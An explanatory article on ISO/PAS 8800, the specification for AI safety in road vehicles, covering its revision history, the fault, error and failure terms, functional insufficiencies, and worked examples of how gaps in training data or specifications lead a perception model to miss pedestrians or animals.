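# AI error causes and functional insufficiencies in ISO/PAS 8800

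## The standard and the safety terms it builds on

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2024. It applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, except mopeds, where AI affects safety. The AI may perform a function itself, such as detecting pedestrians in a camera image, or act as a safety mechanism that guards against the failure of another part of the system.

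ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two existing vehicle safety standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers parts that break and designs that contain mistakes, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but still handle some traffic situations badly. ISO/PAS 8800 also contains a causal model of how an AI component produces wrong outputs.

### Publication and revision

PAS stands for "publicly available specification". ISO issues these documents to meet urgent market needs with a text that experts can agree on quickly. Within six years, ISO must either convert a PAS into an International Standard or withdraw it. For ISO/PAS 8800, that limit is the end of 2030. ISO sells the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs.

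*Road vehicles* (2021), from the German standards institute DIN, gives 10 September 2021 as the start date of the ISO/PAS 8800 project and lists working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", as the group in charge. The group belongs to subcommittee 32 (electrical and electronic components) of ISO's technical committee 22 (road vehicles), which is why the cover is labelled ISO/TC 22/SC 32. Voting on the final draft ran from 21 August to 16 October 2024, and ISO published the document on 13 December.

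According to its scope, ISO/PAS 8800 focuses primarily on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to data instead of programming its behaviour. It excludes software tools that use AI and the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It covers AI outside the vehicle only in terms of its effect on the vehicle, for example when an external detector reports an object to the car.

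ISO/PAS 8800 is being revised. The Serbian standards body, which republishes ISO's project data, lists it at stage 90.92, dated 10 February 2026. In ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, 90 is the review stage and 92 means "repeat an earlier phase"; together they mean that the committee has decided to revise the standard. The 2024 text stays in force during the revision; a withdrawn standard would be listed at 95.99.

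The committee first planned the new edition as a two-part specification of the same quick type, then dropped that plan. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) is listed under 00.98, the code for an abandoned proposal, dated 16 March 2026. On 7 October 2026, two new projects entered the work programme as full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define the vocabulary and concepts for a whole ISO 8800 series, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set general requirements that later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Both are at stage 20.00, which means they have been registered and the next step is to study a working draft.

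Working group 14 is also preparing two technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements. Since 2 June 2026 the group has had one project that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases (DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, 2026) and another on evaluation (DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, 2026).

The 2024 scope names "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" as the three sources of risk in AI elements. The abandoned proposal for a Part 2 kept that list. The scopes ISO registered for the new projects in October 2026 replace it with "AI errors". These scopes can still change, and the shorter wording does not prove that ISO will drop the classes. But the part of the document under revision includes the vocabulary of the 2024 causal model, so anyone who builds a process on its class names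 should expect to translate them later.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition in a part or design that can make it fail. An error is a discrepancy between the value a system computes or measures and the true or specified value. A failure occurs when a component or system stops behaving as intended.

For example, a hairline crack in an electric motor's temperature sensor is a fault. Because of the crack, the controller reads 60 °C while the motor is at 120 °C, and that 60-degree difference is the error. The controller therefore does not reduce the current, and the motor overheats and cuts out on the motorway, which is the failure.

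A system can detect an error and respond before it causes harm. The vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. With this check, a cracked sensor does little harm. But if both sensors drift together, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system doesn't detect the error. ISO classes this as a common mode failure.

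Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on the level at which an engineer is looking. A sensor failure is a fault at the level of the motor controller, and a controller failure is a fault at the level of the vehicle. This matters for AI because a trained model sits inside a software system, which sits inside a vehicle function, so one wrong number can have a different name at each level.

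ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, and it sorts the underlying faults by how they come about:

- A random hardware fault occurs unpredictably during the life of a physical part. The crack in the sensor is one. Nobody can tell which sensor will crack or when, but across a large fleet the cracks follow a probability distribution, so engineers can work with failure rates, set numerical targets and add redundant parts.
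- A systematic fault is a fault of design or process. Suppose a programmer uses the wrong formula to convert the sensor's voltage into degrees above 100 °C. Every vehicle with that software then misreads a hot motor every time the same conditions recur. A second copy of the software has the same mistake in it. Only a change to the design, or to the process that let the mistake through, removes the fault.

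Software does not wear out, so its faults are all systematic. ISO 26262 addresses them with requirements on how engineers specify, design, review and test software. These requirements become stricter as the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) rises from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

In all these cases, a part or its design is faulty. ISO 21448 covers cases where every part is sound and the software runs as written, but the vehicle still does something dangerous. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or reasonably foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour.

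If the developers of a camera-based automatic emergency braking system define "pedestrian" as a person on foot, and so never require braking for someone in a wheelchair, the function has a specification insufficiency because their specification of the required behaviour is incomplete. If they do require that braking, but the camera and its software cannot detect a wheelchair user in dark clothes at 60 metres on an unlit road, the function has a performance insufficiency because the technology does not perform well enough in some situations.

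Either shortcoming can be present in a car for years without effect until it is activated by a triggering condition, meaning the specific conditions of a driving scenario that turn the insufficiency into an error. For the camera, these would be the combination of an unlit road, dark clothing and a certain distance. The hazard occurs only when an insufficiency in the vehicle combines with a triggering condition in its surroundings, so an analysis has to record both to identify when the danger arises.

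A specification insufficiency resembles a systematic fault, since both result from a human mistake during development and recur in every copy of the product. Engineers disagree about whether some AI errors are specification insufficiencies or systematic faults.

### Models, training and the input space

An AI model is a trained mathematical function. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* defines a machine learning model, in wording credited to ISO, as a "mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction" from input data. An AI system is the part of the vehicle's electronics that contains one or more AI models and the processing before and after them, such as software that crops and rescales the camera image or discards detections with a low score. The encompassing system, such as the whole emergency braking function, contains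 the AI system, uses its output and is the source of its safety requirements. An AI error is a discrepancy between the output of an AI system or model and the true or specified value.

A model gets its behaviour from training. In supervised learning, the most common form in vehicle perception, engineers collect many example inputs and attach the right answer to each, for instance a box drawn around every pedestrian in an image. The model is a function f with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. A training program runs the examples through the function, measures with a loss function L how far each output lies from its label, and changes θ in small steps so as to reduce the average loss over the N examples:

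(1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its label. In this procedure, no one writes down what a pedestrian looks like. In ordinary software, a programmer turns a written requirement into instructions, and a reviewer can check the instructions against the requirement. In a trained model, the examples take over much of the written requirement's role, because the sum runs only over the examples. If no image shows a wheelchair user, no term of the sum penalizes a model that misses one. The data thus become part of the specification, but no one can read them as a list of requirements.

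Examples only partly replace a written specification. Developers still have to state in words which objects matter, at what distance, and what miss rate is acceptable, and they have to decide which examples to collect. The table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 reflects this in clause 11, where datasets have a life cycle like that of software, with safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance.

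Two further terms describe the situations a model must handle. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving function is designed to work, such as motorways, dry weather and speeds up to 130 km/h. The input space is the set of all inputs that the AI system may receive, described both by meaning ("a wet road at dusk with two cyclists") and by data format ("1920 by 1080 pixels, three colours, 256 levels each"). The number of different images possible in this format has about 15 million digits. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and most are meaningless noise, so the description by meaning is also needed. The ODD describes roads and weather, while the input space also depends on the sensor. For example, mud on the lens changes the image without changing the road.

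### The division between the two older standards

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses two kinds of risk from AI systems. It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 for risks from malfunctioning behaviour, and extends the concepts and guidance of ISO 21448 for risks from functional insufficiencies. *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the project proposal that the British standards body BSI published for comment, already covered the "insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour" of AI in vehicles.

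ISO/PAS 8800 extends the idea of a functional insufficiency to components that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on situational awareness that a vehicle derives from sensors and algorithms, as in emergency braking or automated driving. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers and ISO 21448 does not. ISO also notes that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology.

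The introduction to the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 named only parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, which cover system development, software and supporting processes. The published text refers to the whole series. This fits the scope better, because the scope includes random hardware errors, and part 5 sets the numerical targets for those.

It is unclear whether the causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 covers only functional insufficiencies or also hardware faults. The introduction first presents the model as a way to explain the sources of functional insufficiencies and to derive safety requirements and risk reduction measures. On the next page, a list of what the document adds to its predecessors describes it as a model "for reasoning about errors and their causes specific to AI systems". This second description is broader, because errors can come from a broken memory chip as well as from a gap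 in the training data. Readers who rely on it will expect the model to include hardware faults, while the first description would lead them to look for those faults elsewhere.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which remains part of the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards. It also does not prescribe detailed characteristics that would make an AI system safe enough because, according to ISO, applications differ too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, each project must build an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The causal model informs that argument, because developers who misidentify the cause of an error will collect evidence for the wrong remedy.

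### What anyone can read without buying the text

A free preview from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) contains the full contents list, foreword and introduction of the published ISO/PAS 8800, and ISO's catalogue page gives the scope. A sample of the August 2024 draft contains an earlier wording of the same front matter, plus the subheadings of the annexes. For the vocabulary of ISO 26262, the free sample from the document seller iTeh stops at entry 3.24, before "failure" (3.50) and "fault" (3.54), but ISO also offers a preview on its Online Browsing Platform. Previews there usually include the terms and definitions, so the definitions in ISO/PAS 8800 may also be free to read.

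The rest of the document, including the causal model, is available only for purchase. The model is in clause 6.7, which begins on page 24 and ends by page 28. The clause has three headings: the cause-and-effect chain, the classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by their impact on safety. The corresponding definitions are in clause 3.4. People without a copy rely on accounts published by committee members and users of the standard, which can simplify the text or reproduce a draft that the committee later changed.

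## How a root cause becomes an AI error

ISO/PAS 8800 traces wrong outputs along a cause-and-effect chain that starts in development and ends on the road. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out a chain of this kind for models trained on labelled examples. Simon Burton, then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, wrote it with deep neural networks in safety functions in mind. For a braking camera that misses pedestrians in dark clothes, the chain has six steps:

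1. Root cause: the team collects most of its images by day, so the training data contain few dark-clothed pedestrians on unlit roads.
2. Insufficiency in the model: after training, the model gives such pedestrians low detection scores.
3. Activating input: one night, the camera delivers an image of a person in a black coat on an unlit road.
4. Erroneous model output: the model marks the person with a score of only 0.2.
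5. Post-processing: the software behind the model discards every detection that scores below 0.5, and the person disappears from the list of objects.
6. Failure of the AI system: the AI system reports an empty road to the braking function.

The first two steps happen during development and the other four in traffic, perhaps years later. Burton calls the activating input a triggering condition, as ISO 21448 does.

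The fifth step separates a wrong model output from a failure of the whole AI system. Burton defines a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that can lead to an unsafe action because post-processing does not compensate for it adequately. Post-processing commonly checks the output for plausibility, compares it with a redundant calculation, or suppresses it when the input looks unlike the training data. It can also make things worse, as in the example, where the model's output contained a weak sign of a person but the fixed threshold discarded it.

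Burton sorts safety measures by where they interrupt the causal chain. Design-time measures, such as collecting more night images, suppress the causes of insufficiencies. Operation-time measures, such as a comparison with radar, keep the remaining errors from becoming failures. Burton uses the term "exacerbating factors" for circumstances that weaken both kinds of measure. For example, engineers cannot easily correct bias in the data when images of a certain class are hard to obtain. If nobody can explain why the model scored the pedestrian at 0.2, it is also hard to write a check that catches similar errors.

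Engineers can follow the chain forwards, from a suspected insufficiency to its possible effects, or backwards, from a hazard to its causes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) works backwards, using the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. Perception software checks whether these conditions hold. If it wrongly reports that they do, the feature activates and the driver lets go where the car still needs steering. The paper's cause tree traces this unintended activation to a latent learning problem in the perception software.

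The ISO 26262 analysis gave the feature only a "quality management" rating, which is below ASIL A, because the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis rated the same hazard as capable of severe injury and only "normally controllable", which is enough for ISO 21448 to require a further risk assessment. The example assumes that the risk is too high and adds a requirement for diverse sensing to keep the feature inside its ODD. This requirement leaves the learning problem in the network but stops its effects further along. Because the example is constructed, it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often learning problems cause such hazards.

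### Where the chain comes from

Burton took the basic sequence of fault, error and failure from the dependability model of Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues, a common reference in computer engineering. In that model, engineers reduce risk by removing the causes of faults or keeping faults from producing dangerous states.

Burton made two changes for machine learning. An insufficiency in the trained model, caused by the training data or the model architecture, replaces the fault, and post-processing comes between the error and the failure. Faults in the software and hardware that run the model follow a similar path, but Burton leaves them to the existing functional safety standards.

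The other predecessor is the model in ISO 21448. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe how it works for a single element of a driving system, such as an object detector. A triggering condition activates an insufficiency in the element, and the resulting error contributes to a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as a lack of braking. This behaviour is dangerous only in certain scenarios, for instance with a stopped car ahead, and even then someone may avert the harm, perhaps by driving the stopped car away. The ISO 21448 chain follows the effects further than Burton's, as far as injury, but Burton's traces the causes further back, to the data and the architecture.

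According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 harmonizes concepts from Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, which concerns machine learning, and Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving. It extends these concepts with guidance on safety requirements, safety analyses and evidence for machine learning. The introduction does not mention Burton or Avizienis. Burton's paper is therefore a guide to the kind of reasoning in clause 6.7, but cannot replace the text of the clause.

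In a real vehicle, several of these chains usually run one after another. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a perception error that causes a prediction error, which causes a planning error. Suppose a detector misses a cyclist. The prediction software then predicts no path for the cyclist, and the planning software turns the vehicle across the cycle lane. Both later components may be sound, because each responds correctly to its input. An investigation that starts with the bad turn has to go back through planning and prediction to find the insufficiency in the detector.

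The fourth step also depends on what counts as a wrong output. Under ISO 26262, identifying an error requires a true or specified value to compare the output with. For a pedestrian detector, the true value is whether a person is at that spot. Prediction software has no such value because several futures are possible, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima count it as an error if the software rules out a plausible one, such as another car turning. They judge planning by how far it departs from a desired driving policy. The chain is therefore easiest to apply to perception, which supplies most of the examples in the literature on ISO/PAS 8800.

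Software engineers may know these terms in a different order, with the error before the fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. For the braking camera, the error in that vocabulary would be the decision to collect images mostly by day, whereas in the vehicle standards it is the score of 0.2. A team that mixes the two vocabularies can agree that "the error has been found" while some members mean the output and others mean the decision.

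### Burton's safety contract and failure rate

To decide whether the end of the chain is acceptable, engineers need a definition of a wrong output that they can test. For all but trivial tasks, nobody can list the correct output for every input. Burton therefore writes the requirement as a contract, which must hold for every input i in the input space I:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i))

A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the technical context, and G for the guarantees about the output. M_S is the whole machine learning system, including the post-processing, and M_M is the trained model inside it. Whenever an input meets the assumptions, the system's output must meet the guarantees.

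For the braking camera, the assumptions could be that the road is inside the ODD and the lens is clean. The guarantees can state which objects the system must find, at what size and distance. They can limit the miss rate or the number of misses in a row, and require the output to stay stable under small changes in lighting or sensor noise. They can also require the model's confidence to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are real objects.

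No test can prove the contract for every possible input. Burton therefore replaces it with a probability, in line with the quantitative acceptance criteria of ISO 21448. Given that the assumptions hold, the probability that the guarantees hold must be at least AC, the acceptance criterion. In this calculation, each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the ODD. Since nobody knows those frequencies exactly, Burton uses a measured failure rate as a substitute:

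λ = (number of inputs that meet A but violate G) / (number of inputs that meet A)

The system passes if 1 − λ > AC. Here the inputs are only the distinct samples in the measurement, weighted equally.

Suppose a team tests the braking camera on 10,000 images and sets AC at 0.998. In 2,000 images the fog is thicker than the ODD allows, so they break the assumptions and drop out. In the remaining 8,000, the model is wrong 40 times, and the post-processing corrects 32 of these errors. Eight violations remain:

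λ = 8 / 8,000 = 0.001, and 1 − λ = 0.999

The system passes, but the model alone would have failed, since 40 errors in 8,000 images give a score of 0.995. The model's required performance depends on which errors the post-processing can catch, so a team that later simplifies the post-processing may have to train a better model.

The same result can hide a failure. Suppose 7,200 of the 8,000 images show daylight, with two violations, and 800 show dusk, with six. Dusk makes up 10% of the test. If it makes up 30% of real driving in the ODD, the failure rate on the road is:

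0.7 × (2 / 7,200) + 0.3 × (6 / 800) ≈ 0.0024

The probability that the guarantees hold is then about 0.9976, and the system no longer meets the criterion, although neither the model nor the test images have changed. Burton acknowledges the problem and asks for test inputs that reflect the expected distribution. That distribution is always partly unknown for a car on public roads, so any measured rate is an approximation.

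Sample size also limits what testing can show. According to Burton, the lower the target failure rate, the more exact the estimate must be. If a system makes no mistake on n independent images, a statistician can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent images without a failure, and successive frames from one drive are far from independent. Burton concludes that tests of the finished system will typically not be enough and that the assurance argument also needs evidence about the insufficiencies inside the model. The earlier links of the chain are useful here because knowing why a model fails helps testers choose inputs on which it is likely to fail.

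### An animal class missing from the training data

In *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), UL Solutions, which sells training and consulting on ISO/PAS 8800, gives an example that begins with an insufficient specification. As a result, the training dataset lacks a certain class of animal. When the vehicle later encounters that animal, the model misses or misclassifies it, which may lead to a collision.

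Suppose a dataset specification lists pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and deer, but not wild boar, and the labelling team follows it exactly. If a few boar appear in the images, they carry no label, so training treats them as background and penalizes the model for drawing a box around them. The model has no class for boar and may have learned to ignore them. When a boar later stands on the road, which is the activating input, the model reports nothing or reports a deer with a low score.

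The result then depends on the post-processing, which UL Solutions does not discuss. If the AI system compares the camera with a radar that reports any solid object, it can still warn the braking function. If it only checks the plausibility of objects the model has found, it has nothing to check and reports a clear road.

In this chain, the gap in the specification causes the gap in the data, which causes the insufficiency in the model. An engineer who works backwards from the missed boar finds the gap in the data before the one in the specification, and may stop there. The team would then collect boar images, retrain the model and pass a new test, but the specification would still have no general rule about large animals. A dataset built from the same specification for another region could leave out moose. To find the root cause, the engineer has to go back until no earlier shortcoming in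 development explains the current one.

The search for a root cause may lead outside the AI team's work. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) points out that the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the safety analyses and requirements for the whole system are already finished. If the analysis of the braking function never considered boar, the AI team receives a requirement that omits them. The paper calls for more guidance on how to connect the system level with the AI level.

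Writers also apply the word "insufficiency" to different steps. UL Solutions says that the animal on the road may reveal a specification insufficiency, a term that refers to the problem's origin. Burton would place the insufficiency in the trained model and count the gap in the data among its causes. Both descriptions fit the same event, so an accident database that records "insufficiency" without the step it refers to will mix the two.

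Testing against Burton's contract cannot reveal this failure. An image of a boar on a dry road meets the assumptions, but the guarantees cover only the listed objects, so an output without the boar satisfies them. The test counts the image as a success, and adding more boar images does not change the measured failure rate. Burton says safety assurance needs an argument that the requirements are free of significant specification insufficiencies, but does not develop one in the paper.

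The output "clear road" is an error under ISO 26262 only because the standard's definition includes differences from the true value as well as from the specified one. The output matches the specified value but not the true one, so developers who compare outputs only with the specification will miss the error. They need a source of truth independent of the specification, such as a second sensor, a person who reviews recordings, or reports from the field.

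### Output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors

So far, every example has involved a model that runs exactly as its developers built it. That covers only one of the three sources of risk in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO applies both to the trained model and to the AI system around it. The same missed pedestrian could come from any of the three:

| Kind of problem | What is wrong | Example |
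|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The trained model handles some inputs badly, although software and hardware work as intended | The model gives low scores to people in dark clothes |
| Systematic error | The design or code contains a mistake | The code that prepares the image swaps the red and blue channels |
| Random hardware error | A physical part fails | A memory cell flips a bit and changes one of the model's parameters |

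These examples illustrate the terms; the definitions are in the paid text of ISO/PAS 8800. An engineer can often narrow down the kind of problem by running the recorded image again on a second vehicle with the same software. If the software now detects the pedestrian, the first vehicle probably had a hardware error. If it misses the pedestrian again, the cause lies in the design, the code or the trained model, and the engineer has to compare the code with its written requirements before attributing the miss to the model.

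Mistakes in ordinary code matter here because an AI system contains more than the model. Nolte and colleagues quote the published definition of an AI system as an "item or element that utilises one or more AI models". An AI model is defined as a construct that infers or predicts "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues read this as including all data-driven algorithms and older expert systems that draw logical conclusions from a knowledge base, but not programs that only apply predefined rules. The program with the swapped colour channels is of this last type. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of battery software, assigns a pre-processing component without AI to ISO 26262, even when the component is part of an AI system.

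ISO changed the wording of the scope during the project. Simkin (2021), in slides made while the document was still an internal draft, gave the scope as "safety-related errors" due to "functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults". In that version, the three items cause the error, as in the chain. The published scope leaves out this step and lists "output insufficiencies" and two kinds of "errors" as the direct source of dangerous vehicle behaviour.

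ISO/PAS 8800 refers to functional insufficiencies in its published introduction and to output insufficiencies in a clause 9 heading, "Restricting the occurrence of AI output insufficiencies". The word "occurrence" suggests that an output insufficiency is an event. The most natural reading is that it is the wrong output, and that a functional insufficiency is the lasting shortcoming in the product that causes it. This is an inference from a heading and needs to be checked against clause 3 of the full text.

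### The standard's own root cause classes

Clause 6.7.2, on the root cause classes, takes up about a page of the paid text. Public accounts of the standard describe the causes in different ways:

- UL Solutions divides functional insufficiencies into performance limitations and specification insufficiencies.
- A vendor's blog post, *ISO PAS 8800 the safety of AI in road vehicles*, gives "data gaps or AI model limitations" as examples of root causes.
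- *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) credits the standard with addressing the lack of robustness, generalization and explainability in neural networks.

None of these accounts presents its list as a quotation from clause 6.7.2. The division used here (specification, training data, model architecture, robustness and generalization) is therefore a working arrangement and should not be cited as ISO's.

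The five headings also belong to different steps of the chain. Specification, training data and architecture are products of development, and a shortcoming in any of them can be a root cause. Robustness and generalization are properties of the trained model, so a lack of either is an insufficiency with causes earlier in the chain. For example, a model may generalize badly because its training data were too narrow. "Poor generalization" and "insufficient data" both correctly describe this problem, but the team needs the second description to know what to change.

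Burton's examples of causes go beyond shortcomings in development. One is ontological uncertainty, or insufficient knowledge of the input domain. Another is a lack of scalable oversight, where checking enough of the system's behaviour takes too many resources. The third is distributional shift, a change in the inputs after training, such as when electric scooters appear in a city that had none when the team collected its images. The team may have made no mistake at the time. Distributional shift therefore counts as a root cause only if the term covers later changes around the car as well as what developers did.

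The free front matter of ISO/PAS 8800 does not settle that question or define "influencing factor", a term that can also come up in discussions of causes. Burton's exacerbating factors sound similar, but they are circumstances that weaken safety measures, and the front matter does not equate the two. In a safety case, an engineer should take the term's meaning from the definitions in clause 3.4 rather than from Burton.

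## Insufficient specification

Two teams given the instruction "detect pedestrians" can build very different detectors. The detectors might differ in whether they report a person on a kick scooter as a pedestrian, or in whether they find people at 80 metres or only at 25. No test can decide which team is right, because the instruction does not define what counts as a missed detection.

In the paper on the causal chain, Burton gives a similar phrase, "detect a pedestrian in the road", as an example of a superficial requirement. Developers must also state which characteristics make someone a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect them, how much of the body other objects may hide (occlusion), and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before the car does something unsafe. In Burton's fuller version, the function must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical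 range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. Burton leaves the range, N, the detection rate and the permitted position error open because they depend on the application.

Some values in a specification can be derived from others. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, the system needs half a second to react, and a wet road allows braking at 4 m/s². The car covers 7 metres before it brakes and 24 metres while braking, so it needs 31 metres to stop. If the detector must find pedestrians from 40 metres, the car has 9 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.64 seconds. At 30 images per second, the detector can miss a pedestrian in 19 images in a row and the car can still stop in time. At 60 km/h the stopping distance is 43 metres, so the 40-metre requirement is unsafe even for a detector that never misses. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning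 (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives requirements for a stop sign detector from similar quantities.

In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, Mickle and Nelson (2025) start with a requirement that limits the probability of a detector missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row to 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers may be unable to compute this probability because the input space is so complex, so Mickle and Nelson replace it with two requirements that a team can check. The detector must not miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row in 10⁸ hours of driving, and the developers must demonstrate sufficient diversity, for example different types of pedestrians.

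The first of these requirements is much stricter than the original limit. About 3 million hours without a double miss would support a rate below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, if the hours are independent and representative. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would collect those hours in 125 days, but would need more than 11 years to collect 10⁸ hours. The diversity requirement is still necessary, because a fleet can collect millions of hours and rarely meet a wheelchair user at night. The specification also needs to give a distance for "nearby" and a frame rate for "twice in a row."

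### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "semantic gap" as the difference between what designers intend and what they specify. The intentions are implicit and ambiguous, and they cover more than the explicit specification engineers use to build the system. The paper attributes the gap to the environment, the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

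City traffic contains road users of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and it keeps changing as new forms of transport appear and people adapt to automated cars. For example, pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop may step into the road sooner. Burton and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to completely specify the operating environment for automated driving in cities.

To cope with this environment, the system must combine several kinds of sensor, interpret the scene and predict what other road users will do, which makes it complex. A machine learning model can learn a function that nobody can write down as rules, but it might rate an object as a pedestrian with 83% probability in one video frame, and in the next, which looks the same to a person, as a pedestrian with 26% and a road sign with 67%. The paper describes a "no free lunch" effect, in which developers avoid specifying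 the behaviour but then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches their intention, for which they need a statement of that intention.

Moving decisions from the driver to the system matters because human drivers used to handle situations the specification missed. A driver assistance system can still leave a confusing situation to the driver. An SAE Level 4 system drives without a human backup, so its specification has to cover every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

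ISO 21448 allows for incomplete requirements, a concept that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as a response to the complexity of public roads. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for specification insufficiencies.

Manufacturers can narrow the specification gap by restricting the function. Burton and colleagues describe motorway systems that do not overtake and work only on certain stretches and in limited weather, and city systems that stay inside a mapped area. Redundant sensors and plausibility checks also reduce the requirements on the trained model, but they add components and cost.

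### Three ways to get a specification wrong

Developers can define the input space too narrowly, misstate the required behaviour, or set the wrong acceptance threshold. Clause 9.5 of ISO/PAS 8800 has separate headings for refining the input space, restricting output insufficiencies, and designing metrics and thresholds, which roughly match these failures. The division into three failures is provisional and does not come from ISO.

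A team might assume that the sun is always at least ten degrees above the horizon because its test drives took place around midday in summer. If the car then drives towards a sun at four degrees on a winter morning, glare may hide a pedestrian from the camera. The team has defined the input space too narrowly. Under Burton's contract, the image breaks an assumption and does not count towards the measured failure rate, so the system can still pass its test with a perfect score.

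A narrow input space is not dangerous if the car can recognize inputs outside it. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or too noisy or that show camera damage, and the rejection can put the encompassing system into a safe state. The danger comes from a limit that is specified but not checked during operation. Burton therefore asks for a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and continue to hold during operation.

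Developers have a practical reason to keep the input space small. Hawkins gives a simplified list of conditions for a road sign detector, with four levels each for rain, fog and glare and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible, and the example's data requirements call for samples of every viable one. The list omits falling snow, and adding it with four levels would raise the total to 6,912.

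A specification might state the required behaviour wrongly by forbidding a car to cross the solid line in the middle of the road. If an obstacle blocks the lane, human drivers often cross the line to keep traffic moving, and Burton and colleagues warn that a car which sticks to fixed rules may risk a rear-end collision. The rule is clear and easy to test, and a car that follows it passes every test derived from it. More training data would not help, because the car already does what is specified.

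In perception, a specification error can lie in the labelling instructions. Hawkins's data requirements call for a box around the whole sign even when something covers part of it. Suppose the instructions for a pedestrian dataset instead call for a box around only the visible part of the body. A person whose lower half is behind a parked car then gets a box of half the height. If later software estimates distance from the height of the box, it places someone 20 metres away at 40 metres. The car then brakes too late, even though the detector has reproduced its labels exactly.

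A performance threshold can be inadequate even when the input space and the required behaviour are specified correctly. Suppose a team requires a detector to find pedestrians in 95% of images and tests it on 20 people, each visible in 100 images. A detector that always finds 19 of them and never finds the twentieth scores 1,900 out of 2,000, or exactly 95%. It meets the requirement, but a vehicle relying on it could hit the twentieth person. Burton therefore suggests limiting successive errors and how errors are spread across classes of input, in addition to the average error rate.

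Engineers can also set the wrong threshold when they translate it from one level of the vehicle to another. The vehicle team might require a position error below one metre, while the AI team measures how far the predicted box overlaps the true one. Hawkins asks for a justification that the limit on the AI team's metric satisfies the original requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. If this is right, the AI team may receive a precise error rate that nobody has properly derived from the vehicle's acceptable risk.

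The three failures can overlap. In the braking calculation, the 40-metre requirement becomes unsafe when the manufacturer raises the permitted speed from 50 to 60 km/h. One engineer might call this a wrong threshold, while another might say the team widened the input space without revising the required behaviour. The remedy is the same either way, so a record of the problem should name both the class of failure and the requirement that has to change.

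Mickle and Nelson list insufficient specification as a cause of functional insufficiencies, next to problems with data and design. In a sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton treats under-specification as a cause of poor generalization, which leads to missed pedestrians.

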